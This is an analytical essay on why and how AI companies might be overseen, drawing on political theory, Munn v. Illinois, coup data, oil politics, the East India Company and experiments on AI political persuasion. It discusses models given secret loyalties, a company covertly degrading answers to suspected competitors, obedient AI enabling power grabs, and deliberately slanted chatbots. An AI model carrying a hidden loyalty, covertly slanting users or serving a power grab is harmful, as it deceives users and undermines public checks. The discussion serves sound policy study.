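Those who argue from democratic authority think people should have a say in decisions that bind them, whether or not the decisions are good. A Townhall column makes a similar point, though it opposes votes on technology. It argues that democracy is valuable because it lets people consent to the power that governs them and remove it when it fails, not because voters get the answers right.

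Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. On a narrow view, only people who have to obey the decision are. Nobody has to obey Anthropic, so this view covers an AI company only where its choices work like rules, for example when officials use its model to decide on visas or welfare payments. On a broad view, everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say. AI companies' decisions easily meet that condition, but so do many decisions that nobody thinks need a vote, such as opening a supermarket that can ruin the shops nearby. The broad view is also hard to put into practice, because AI affects people in every country and no national election includes them all.

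Another dispute is over what the public should decide. The newsletter Obsolete argues that any legitimate process would begin with whether to build a general substitute for human labour, and that Amodei has already made this decision for everyone else. It compares him to an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to governments having a say in their use. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise objects that AI companies deploy dangerous technology without the people's consent. Safety inspectors could not meet this objection, because they check how a company builds its product and don't decide whether it should be built.

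People can also have a say through bodies other than parliaments. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms. He prefers them to ordinary regulation because they would restrain the companies without giving governments too much power. Boards for frontier developers would need expert help and access to information that these companies now keep secret.

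### Businesses that the public depends on

In the 1870s Illinois set a maximum price for storing grain in Chicago's warehouses. The owners objected that this took their property without due process of law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on the English judge Matthew Hale, who had written two centuries earlier that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer a purely private matter. Hale was writing about ports, and vLex's *Affected With a Public Interest* explains that he thought an owner who invited the public to use his wharf and crane could charge only reasonable rates.

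The ruling rested on the fact that grain from a large part of the country had to pass through the owners' warehouses. Nobody had to show that the owners were wicked. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen warehouses of this type and agreed on their prices every year. A year after the ruling, Justice Joseph Bradley explained it as one about monopoly. But Waite's court also mentioned that governments had long regulated bakers and innkeepers, who usually have competitors, so monopoly can't be the whole explanation.

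The doctrine proved hard to apply, and in 1934 the Court stopped using it to decide which businesses a state could regulate. The doctrine is still plausible as a moral argument. An owner has a weaker claim to be left alone when other people cannot manage without the owner's property.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay by Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares AI to railroads, electricity and telecommunications. The comparison will be a good one if hospitals, schools and small firms come to depend on two or three models. But the public-function argument mainly supports fair prices, equal access and perhaps notice before a company cuts somebody off. A company could provide all of these and still have built a secret loyalty into its model.

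### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases show how the grounds for oversight differ. In the first, a well-meaning chief executive has sole control of a very capable AI system. In the second, a reckless chief executive controls a weak system that few people use. In the third, an elected government owns and runs the most capable AI in existence. In the fourth, fifty firms of similar size compete, and none is far ahead. The table shows whether each ground would support oversight in each case.

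| Case | Threat | Domination | Democratic authority | Public function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning controller | Only if the remaining risk is large enough | Yes | Yes | If the public depends on the system |
| Reckless controller, weak AI | A little, in proportion to the harm | Hardly any | Hardly any | No |
| Elected government | If the risk is large enough | Yes, beyond elections | Elections supply much of it | Does not apply |
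| Fifty firms | Less against power grabs, more against accidents | Little, if people can switch | On whether to build at all | Little, if they really compete |

If the threat to others is the ground for oversight, the well-meaning chief executive's character matters. A long record of restraint makes harm less likely, and might even show that an expensive inspectorate isn't worthwhile, though he could still make a sincere mistake or be succeeded by someone worse. On the domination and democratic grounds, his character is irrelevant. Konwinski, who writes that "good intentions are not a governance system," takes this view of a policy that let Anthropic secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski thinks the bad decision was less of a problem than the company's assumption that it was entitled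 to make it.

The case for overseeing the reckless controller rests mainly on the threat he poses to others, and ordinary product-safety law may be enough for him. But a weak system can still be important. If a power grid came to depend on his mediocre model, the public-function argument would apply to him in full.

An elected government has a much better democratic claim than a chief executive, at least with respect to its own citizens. But Pettit argues that a state strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to dominate them, so citizens must share equally in controlling it. According to *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), this control rests, on Pettit's view, on voting, protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution. An army of obedient machines could make revolution impossible even while elections continued. On the domination ground, then,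 winning an election would not entitle a government to such an army without further checks. *Munn* does not help here, because it concerned public control of private property, and Waite told people who feared abuse by legislatures to go to the polls.

If fifty firms were competing, each would find it harder to take over a country, because the other forty-nine would have comparable AI. But if each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Someone concerned about the threat to others might therefore want fewer firms than someone concerned about domination. Competition also doesn't answer Obsolete's democratic objection, since fifty firms can still change society in ways that nobody chose.

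When oversight could end also depends on its ground. If the ground is the threat to others, oversight ends when its expected benefits no longer outweigh its burdens, perhaps after decades of safe operation. If the ground is domination, oversight should last as long as the power does, even with a clean record, because oversight is what keeps people free. If the ground is democratic, voters can relax oversight whenever they like, provided that they can bring it back. In *Munn*, the owner could escape public control by withdrawing his property from public use. That rule works badly for AI, because a company that stopped selling its best model and kept it for internal use would escape control while having the exclusive access that worries people who study coups.

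Who should do the overseeing also depends on the ground for it. A panel of technical experts might be ideal for reducing risk, but it would give the public a say only if it answered to the public. And if a company invited the evaluators in and could ask them to leave, everyone else would still depend on the company's goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kindly master.

Anyone who accepts the domination or the democratic ground can therefore justify some oversight of a well-meaning controller without proving that he is dangerous. They still need the threat ground to decide how much to put into oversight, because neither of the other two shows when an additional check's burdens outweigh its benefits.

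### Restricting people who have done nothing wrong

A controller could fairly complain that oversight restricts him for what he might do. Mill shared some of this worry, because he thought the government's power to prevent crimes was more open to abuse than its power to punish them, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. But he still accepted some prevention. He opposed banning the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses, and suggested that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would take an honest buyer a few minutes. A duty to report training decisions resembles Mill's register, but a power to veto a product is much more restrictive and needs a correspondingly better reason.

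The complaint has less force against the other grounds. A club can require two signatures on every cheque without accusing its treasurer of theft. Avoiding the accusation helps in practice, because arguments based on threat tend to become arguments about whether Altman or Musk is a decent man, which outsiders are badly placed to judge.

### Whether domination is everywhere

Several philosophers think that Pettit's idea of freedom counts too many people as unfree. Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could crush his neighbours but spends his days foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer concedes that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them any less free. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* sets out the general objection that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would be free, because a rogue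 police officer or a mugger could interfere with any of us at any time. The critics hold instead that people are unfree in proportion to how probable interference is. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, also criticise other philosophers' compromise between the liberal and republican conceptions.

Simpson takes the objection furthest. Suppose a slave has three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. Pettit must apparently call the slave dominated, because only the masters' goodwill protects him. But everybody is in the same position with neighbours who could gang up on them. The police don't solve this, because the state could dominate people too. Only the people acting together can restrain the state, and a people strong enough to do that could also overpower any individual. Simpson concludes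 that republican freedom is impossible.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that people who might conceivably gang up are not yet able to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together, and both may want to. But the neighbours are not able to do so unless each knows about the other's wish and there is an obvious plan for acting on it, and sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky. In a contrasting example, every white customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knows that the others will help to throw out a Black visitor. Those customers can act at once, so they dominate him even if none of them acts.

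This seems a good enough answer for AI, because a controller can act on his own decision without needing accomplices. For less clear cases, Simpson takes a useful test from Kolodny. We suppose that someone tries to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed, and see whether he succeeds. A chief executive whose engineers would refuse to help him fails, so he does not dominate. If he replaced them with AI systems that obeyed him, he would succeed, so automation could create domination without any change in his intentions.

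Kramer's giant is harder to answer. Anyone who finds the giant harmless will want to know how likely a controller is to interfere, and the domination ground then becomes the threat ground, dependent on the same unmeasurable probability. Lovett and Pettit give probability a role, since they want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible whatever the powerful person comes to want. But they would still consider his power a problem even if he would almost certainly never use it. Simpson sees a risk that this dispute will become a standoff over terminology, and it is hard to see what argument would persuade someone who disagrees.

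Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue. That is true of neighbours, because nobody can put a check on every possible crowd. But a board, a court or a regulator could check a single chief executive, so Simpson's conclusion is a much weaker reason to rely on that executive's virtue.

### Property and speech

Justice Stephen Field, dissenting in *Munn*, warned that the ruling left all property and all business at the mercy of a legislative majority. The majority answered that regulation only sometimes takes away an owner's property, and that governments had regulated similar trades for centuries. For Pettit, ownership is a liberty that exists under rules, and the rules are acceptable only if they leave people able to look one another in the eye. Pettit (2006) argued that this limits property and exchange without making them suspect. Field still had a point,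 because nearly every business affects the public somehow. The public-function argument should therefore cover only services that people cannot replace without serious loss, rather than any service that is popular.

The objection from free speech is stronger. A model's answers on contested questions are a little like a newspaper's editorial line, and an official who could dictate them would have a dangerous power. This is a good reason not to let governments approve a model's opinions, but a much weaker reason to forbid outsiders from checking whether a company trains its model as it publicly claims to, or whether the model has a hidden loyalty. Users also have an interest in speech. If Aytac is right about social media, a private company can restrict political debate without any official's involvement, and Pettit thinks equal freedom may require some limits on who controls the mass media.

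### Customers and competitors as a check

Townhall argues that executives already answer to the market because the market is a form of democracy. In its view, customers tell even people like Musk and Jeff Bezos whether their ideas are popular, and competition protects the public from private tyranny the way the Constitution protects it from the government.

For ordinary products this is largely right. If an assistant gives bad answers or costs too much, people can switch to another. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related concession, citing Apple as evidence that customers often want more control over their data, which gives companies a commercial reason to offer it.

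The check is weaker for decisions that customers cannot see, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, and for decisions that they like. A head of state who buys robot soldiers that obey him without question is happy with that obedience. The people those soldiers might be used against are not customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Customers also seldom act together. Lovett and Pettit observe that consumers affect prices without any shared purpose. Participants in a boycott do share a purpose, but they can only refuse to buy, and cannot inspect a company's training records or reverse an order.

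Konwinski argues that frontier AI is not a truly competitive market, because working at the frontier increasingly depends on the permission of a few individuals. He wants universities, governments and philanthropists to fund a research commons with enough computing power to matter, though he admits it would not match the budgets of the largest companies. Someone who trusts competition, as Townhall does, has a reason to support something like this, because markets need alternatives.

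The market argument is strongest in the case of the fifty firms and weak in the case of the well-meaning controller if he has no serious rival.

### Whether voters would block useful technology

Townhall also argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It cites a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses.

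This is a persuasive argument against holding a referendum on each invention. But oversight seldom works that way, and the column praises the American founders for filtering democracy through representatives. Voters can choose the people who set the limits and leave individual products to companies. Aytac's citizen boards would be another filter, giving a small group time to study a question before deciding it.

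The objection is more serious for those who want the public to decide whether anyone should build human-level AI. Obsolete agrees that the public would refuse, and thinks this makes the project illegitimate. Townhall expects a similar refusal but thinks it would be a mistake. How serious a mistake depends on what people would lose. On the threat ground, a ten-year delay to a cure counts against oversight like any other harm it causes. But on the democratic ground, the public may be entitled to make serious mistakes about its own future, as it already is about taxes and wars. Townhall's own distinction between legitimacy and competence supports that conclusion, although the column uses it to argue for keeping voters away from the economy.

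### The facts each ground needs

If the threat to others is the ground for oversight, the relevant facts are how likely the people who control AI are to do serious harm and how much oversight would reduce that likelihood. History can show how often people in comparable positions abused their power. Experiments can show whether AI would give a controller the means to do serious harm, and documented decisions can show something about how particular controllers behave. This evidence narrows the range of reasonable estimates but does not produce a reliable number.

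The domination and democratic grounds for oversight both depend on whether checks exist. The useful questions are who can block or reverse a controller's decision, whether they can do so without the controller's permission, and whether they would find out in time. The domination ground also depends on whether the controller's decisions affect people's basic liberties, and the democratic ground on whether those who can block a decision are accountable to the people it binds.

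The strength of the public-function argument depends on how many people and institutions rely on a system, how long they would need to replace it, and what they would lose in the meantime. Market share is a rough guide at best, since customers may find it easy to leave a company with a large share, and a company with a small share may run the software of every hospital in a region.

Lawyers and economists can study checks and dependence now by examining voting rights, contracts and procurement records, whereas they would have to wait for attempted power grabs to learn how often those happen.

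## What earlier concentrations of power show

Political scientists have counted the many attempts to take over countries without AI, and historians know a good deal about private companies that governed territory or dominated an industry. This evidence helps show whether control of one important resource, such as an army or an oilfield, tends to lead to control of a society, and what prevented it when it didn't.

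### Coups and the people who carry them out

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. It includes only open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Coups have become less common since the mid-1960s. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* gives around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010.

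The dissertation *coups and regimes* records 491 coup attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the average country faced an attempt in about 4% of years. Few countries are close to that average. Africa and the Americas had more than two thirds of the attempts that Powell and Thyne counted. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded, and parts of Europe were dictatorships for much of that time.

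In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh compiled his own list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Sutton (2016), reviewing the book under the same title, reports Singh's finding that coups were possibly more likely in states that were neither strongly democratic nor strongly authoritarian, and in poor states where earlier coups had succeeded. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Economic growth does not guarantee protection from coups, since Thailand has had around twenty since 1932 despite having one of the world's fastest-growing economies. Even so, a citizen of a rich and long-established democracy could reasonably think that the risk of an ordinary coup is very small.

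Military coups are much more likely to succeed when the plotters already hold political power. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, studied 477 attempts by military officers between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and members of a ruling junta, succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for other officers. Political position mattered more than rank. Colonel Nasser was an outsider when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952, but an insider when he pushed General Naguib aside in 1954, because by then he sat on the junta. Albrecht and colleagues also found that in autocracies, coups by outsiders roughly doubled the chance of a transition to democracy, while coups by insiders had no significant effect on it.

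Singh's theory that soldiers follow whichever side they expect to win would explain the insiders' advantage, because a general can more easily convince soldiers that he has already won. Sutton objects that high-ranking officers may simply command more force. The Soviet coup of August 1991 supports Singh's theory, because it failed even though all the senior officers backed it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The same review mentions a harder case for his theory, the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, in which the plotters captured the state broadcaster and still lost. On either explanation, the plotters failed because too few other people cooperated.

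A low rate of coups in the past is weak evidence about a future in which AI can replace soldiers. The historical record shows only how often coups happen, so we can't tell from it whether they are rare because few people want to carry them out or because few can find the help. Suppose, as an invented example, that in some group of democracies 100 people per decade would like to seize power, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding enough accomplices and succeeding. We would then expect one successful coup per century. If obedient machines raised each person's chance to 1 in 20, we would expect five per decade, even though nobody had become more ambitious.

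The success rate of coups is no more informative. Capozza points out in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose when to act, and do so once their prospects justify the risk of being hanged. On this view, a success rate near one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence of how well the government can defend itself. If AI made coups easier, people with weaker plots might also attempt them, so the number of successful coups could rise while the success rate stayed near one half.

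The standard counts also omit the people this argument is most concerned with. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 cases in which a sitting leader seized extra power, because they were studying attempts to remove leaders. But Davidson thinks a head of state with openly loyal military AI would have the easiest route to a coup. Company executives would not appear in the data either, because they are not part of the state. Totals also vary a lot with the definition. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader one, lists 1,161 coup events, including 472 that succeeded.

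### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some direct evidence on whether AI can do part of the work of human enforcers comes from facial recognition, an older kind of AI than today's chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the facial-recognition systems that local police forces in China bought during the 2010s. They searched almost three million government contracts for these purchases and matched the purchases with news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

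Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Fast economic growth or some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only differences in unrest that were predictable from the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has no obvious direct effect on police contracts. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

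It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy the systems where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition technology cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no such difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

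Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the systems, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a modest example of a ruler needing fewer people to enforce his will.

The finding about suppression is less secure than the one about purchases. In the simplest analysis, the reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the usual 5% level after adjustment for differences in population. The data on unrest also come from news reports in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly allow reports of local unrest, and found similar results for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

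The technology strengthened a government that already ruled and that remained in charge of the police. The study does not suggest that making the technology gave anyone political control, though the companies did well from it. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and it was about three times as likely to start exporting.

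*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that governments outside China also want the technology as a means of control.

### Governments that live on oil

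Forethought fears a "resource curse" if governments come to depend on revenue from AI companies, and oil is the closest precedent. An oilfield needs few workers and brings in money that the government doesn't have to persuade its citizens to pay. Whether oil makes countries less democratic is disputed.

The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm products did not. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which makes citizens less inclined to demand a say in government. They can also afford large security forces. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving many people into industrial and service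 jobs, where they might organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests, greater reliance on resources went with more democracy.

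Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once producing countries nationalised their oil industries, the money went to their rulers.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that a ruler receives and can spend without asking anyone. Taxes on AI companies could provide such money. But the government would not own the companies, as it owns a nationalised oilfield, so they could threaten to move elsewhere. The research on oil can't show how much influence that threat would give them. Very capable AI might also remove most citizens' wages and their ability to strike, which oil did not do.

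The dispute is mostly about whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The oil research therefore gives some reason to fear that AI revenue would help existing autocrats, but much less reason to expect established democracies to fail just because they collected taxes from fewer payers.

### The East India Company

The British East India Company is the strongest precedent for a company that came to control a society. In a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda uses it to argue that today's AI companies are competing for power as well as profit. Merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and it eventually minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Mukunda writes that it raised them during the famine of 1769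 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

The British Parliament could legally have stopped the company at any time, since the company depended on a charter from the state. But in the 1770s, according to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took money from it. Parliament passed a law to regulate the company in 1773, and in 1784 it created a government board to supervise its rule. The company went on conquering territory under this supervision for decades.

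The East India Company had taxed Bengal for 93 years when Britain took over its lands and army in 1858. The immediate cause was the uprising of 1857, which began among the company's Indian soldiers. The rebels lost, but the uprising destroyed confidence in the company as a ruler.

The takeover checked the company but did little for the people the company had ruled. They got another foreign government, which answered to Britain and which they could not vote out. Similarly, an American AI regulator might protect Americans well from an executive and still leave everyone else subject to decisions made in Washington.

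An important difference between the East India Company and an AI developer is that the company had an army. Its troops had defeated the local rulers before it won the right to tax Bengal. Mukunda concedes that no AI company has a quarter of a million people under arms, but suggests that one might not need them in an age of drones. An AI company would still have to acquire the drones, and a state would have to fail to stop it.

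### Standard Oil and the great industrialists

Standard Oil shows how much power a company could gain without an army. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in 1870, and by about 1880 it controlled around 90% of American oil refining. Ohio's supreme court ruled against the company's structure in 1892, but the owners reorganised the business in New Jersey. Congress had passed a general law against monopolies in 1890, but the federal government did not sue Standard Oil under it until 1906. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, as The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* recounts.

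The break-up of Standard Oil came about thirty years after the company became dominant. By 1911 competitors with access to new oilfields had already reduced its share of refining to about two thirds, so competition caused some of the decline that people now credit to the Court. The break-up did not make Rockefeller poor. Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, notes that he kept significant shareholdings in the successor companies. But throughout those decades Rockefeller controlled an industry, not the courts or the army.

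The Economist's April 2026 article is the most systematic attempt to compare the heads of AI companies with men like Rockefeller. The magazine looked at 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years and chose the five people most responsible for controlling and spreading each. It compared their personal wealth, how firmly they controlled their companies, and the companies' revenue, employment and market value at their peak, adjusting the figures for the size of the economy or the population at the time. The Economist calls the result only its best estimate because its judgment of control was subjective and data on the earlier tycoons were often poor.

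Henry Ford ranked first. His wealth peaked at more than 1% of American GDP, less than Rockefeller's 1.5%, but his company employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925 and his family owned all of it. Elon Musk ranked eighth, mainly because of his car and rocket companies. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, all ranked in the bottom half. Their organisations have relatively few workers, and none of them controls his company as Ford controlled his.

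This is good evidence that the heads of AI companies don't yet have the economic weight of the greatest industrialists. It is weaker evidence about what they could do with much more capable AI, and The Economist accepts that they may be many years from the height of their power. Its use of employment to measure power is also a problem, because workers can constrain their employer. Ford's large workforce gave him influence over many lives, but in 1941 a strike at his main plant forced him to accept a union that he had fought for years. An AI company that can do without employees scores lower on this measure, whereas the scaling claim treats that ability as the main danger.

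Ford's career also fits poorly with the scaling claim. In 1917 more than 40% of the cars on American roads were his Model Ts, yet the following year he ran for the Senate in Michigan and lost. Other tycoons came closer to government. The banker John Pierpont Morgan in effect acted as the country's central bank during the financial panic of 1907, and Andrew Mellon was treasury secretary while he continued to direct his industrial businesses. Congress responded to Morgan's role by creating the Federal Reserve in 1913. That took only six years, perhaps because the panic had made the problem obvious and few people wanted to depend on one elderly banker again.

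### What past rates and analogies can establish

Even if AI changed nothing about coups, the historical record could not measure small risks precisely. Suppose that 25 established democracies had each gone 75 years without a successful coup, a total of 1,875 country-years. If the true risk were 0.16% per country per year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no coups in that time. That annual risk adds up to about 1.6% over ten years. In the earlier example, a $100 billion inspectorate was worth its cost if it cut the ten-year risk by 0.2 percentage points. So a record with no coups would be compatible with a risk large enough to justify that inspectorate or one far too small to justify it.

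Single cases have a different weakness, which is that people choose them knowing how they ended. Writers will think of the East India Company or of the many railway and car companies that never governed anyone, depending on whether they fear AI companies. The Economist's method is less prone to this bias because it picked people for their role in spreading a technology. None of the tycoons it names ruled the United States. But they all operated in that one country, which had working courts and elections throughout, so their record is little guide to how a company might fare against a weaker state.

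We can use these cases to identify the checks that worked and ask whether AI would weaken them. The revolt of 1857 and the strike of 1941 both depended on people whose work the companies needed, and AI could remove that kind of check. The lawsuit against Standard Oil depended on judges and officials who did not work for Rockefeller, so replacing his entire workforce with machines would not have affected them.

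But courts and legislatures were often slow. America could safely take thirty years to deal with Standard Oil because Rockefeller could not use that time to make himself independent of the government. If a controller could use the time to build an obedient army or make the state dependent on his systems, a check imposed thirty years later might be useless.

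## Experiments on persuasion, biased models and obedience to power-seekers

Researchers have begun to test by experiment whether AI changes people's political opinions and whether it would refuse to help somebody take power. We can't learn either from history. The results bear on two assumptions behind the scaling claim: that AI companies could gain control by influencing what people believe, and that AI systems would obey whoever controls them.

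### How far AI can shift political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a language model persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, they used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. Training and instructions worked by getting the models to give more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also made that information less accurate.

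This result weakens the scaling claim a little. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, only developers who can afford the largest models would have very persuasive ones. But a political campaign with an ordinary model and some expertise could probably achieve a good part of the same persuasiveness.

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. They were randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

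The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
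|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public was reliably better than the AI.

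The AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it can write ordinary arguments, not from finding arguments no human could think of. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader had told them something false.

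In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say in surveys, though only £1 was at stake.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) mainly tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes their experiments around the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Each participant had a short conversation with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than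 video advertisements usually do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, bots arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters towards him, and bots arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters towards her.

### How long the effect lasts and who agrees to talk

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

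A single conversation with AI can have a small persuasive effect that lasts most of a year. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Whether they do matters more than exactly how fast one conversation's effect fades, because someone who uses an assistant every day might have hundreds of conversations between elections.

All of these effects also depend on people agreeing to talk to the AI. Hackenburg's participants had signed up for online studies that paid about £12 an hour. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). A voter who gets an unwanted message from a campaign's chatbot can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the amount of political material people see generally varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a very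 persuasive AI that few people talk to may achieve little.

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to persuade people to listen. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics.

### Chatbots with a deliberate slant

Slanting a chatbot takes little effort. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), researchers built a fact-checking chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, limited its searches to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites, and instructed it to express the principles usually associated with that side. This required no retraining, so a business that builds on someone else's model could do the same.

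Fisher and colleagues tested in 2025 whether such a slant affects users. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that conversations with partisan chatbots moved people's policy opinions, and how they divided up a public budget, towards the chatbot's side, even when they supported the other party. The left-wing and right-wing chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques but framed the issues differently, for example as matters of fairness or of security. Participants who recognised the bias were hardly less affected by it, and those who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected.

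Fisher's result suggests that noticing an AI's influence may not help users very much, although critics of AI companies often worry about influence that users don't notice. A person can see that an answer favors one side and still remember the arguments for that side, having heard few for the other.

A warning from someone else can have more effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, each of whom disagreed with most academic economists on an economic policy question. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that the developer had trained it on data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT still persuaded people across issues and parties, but the belief that it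 was biased against them made it less persuasive.

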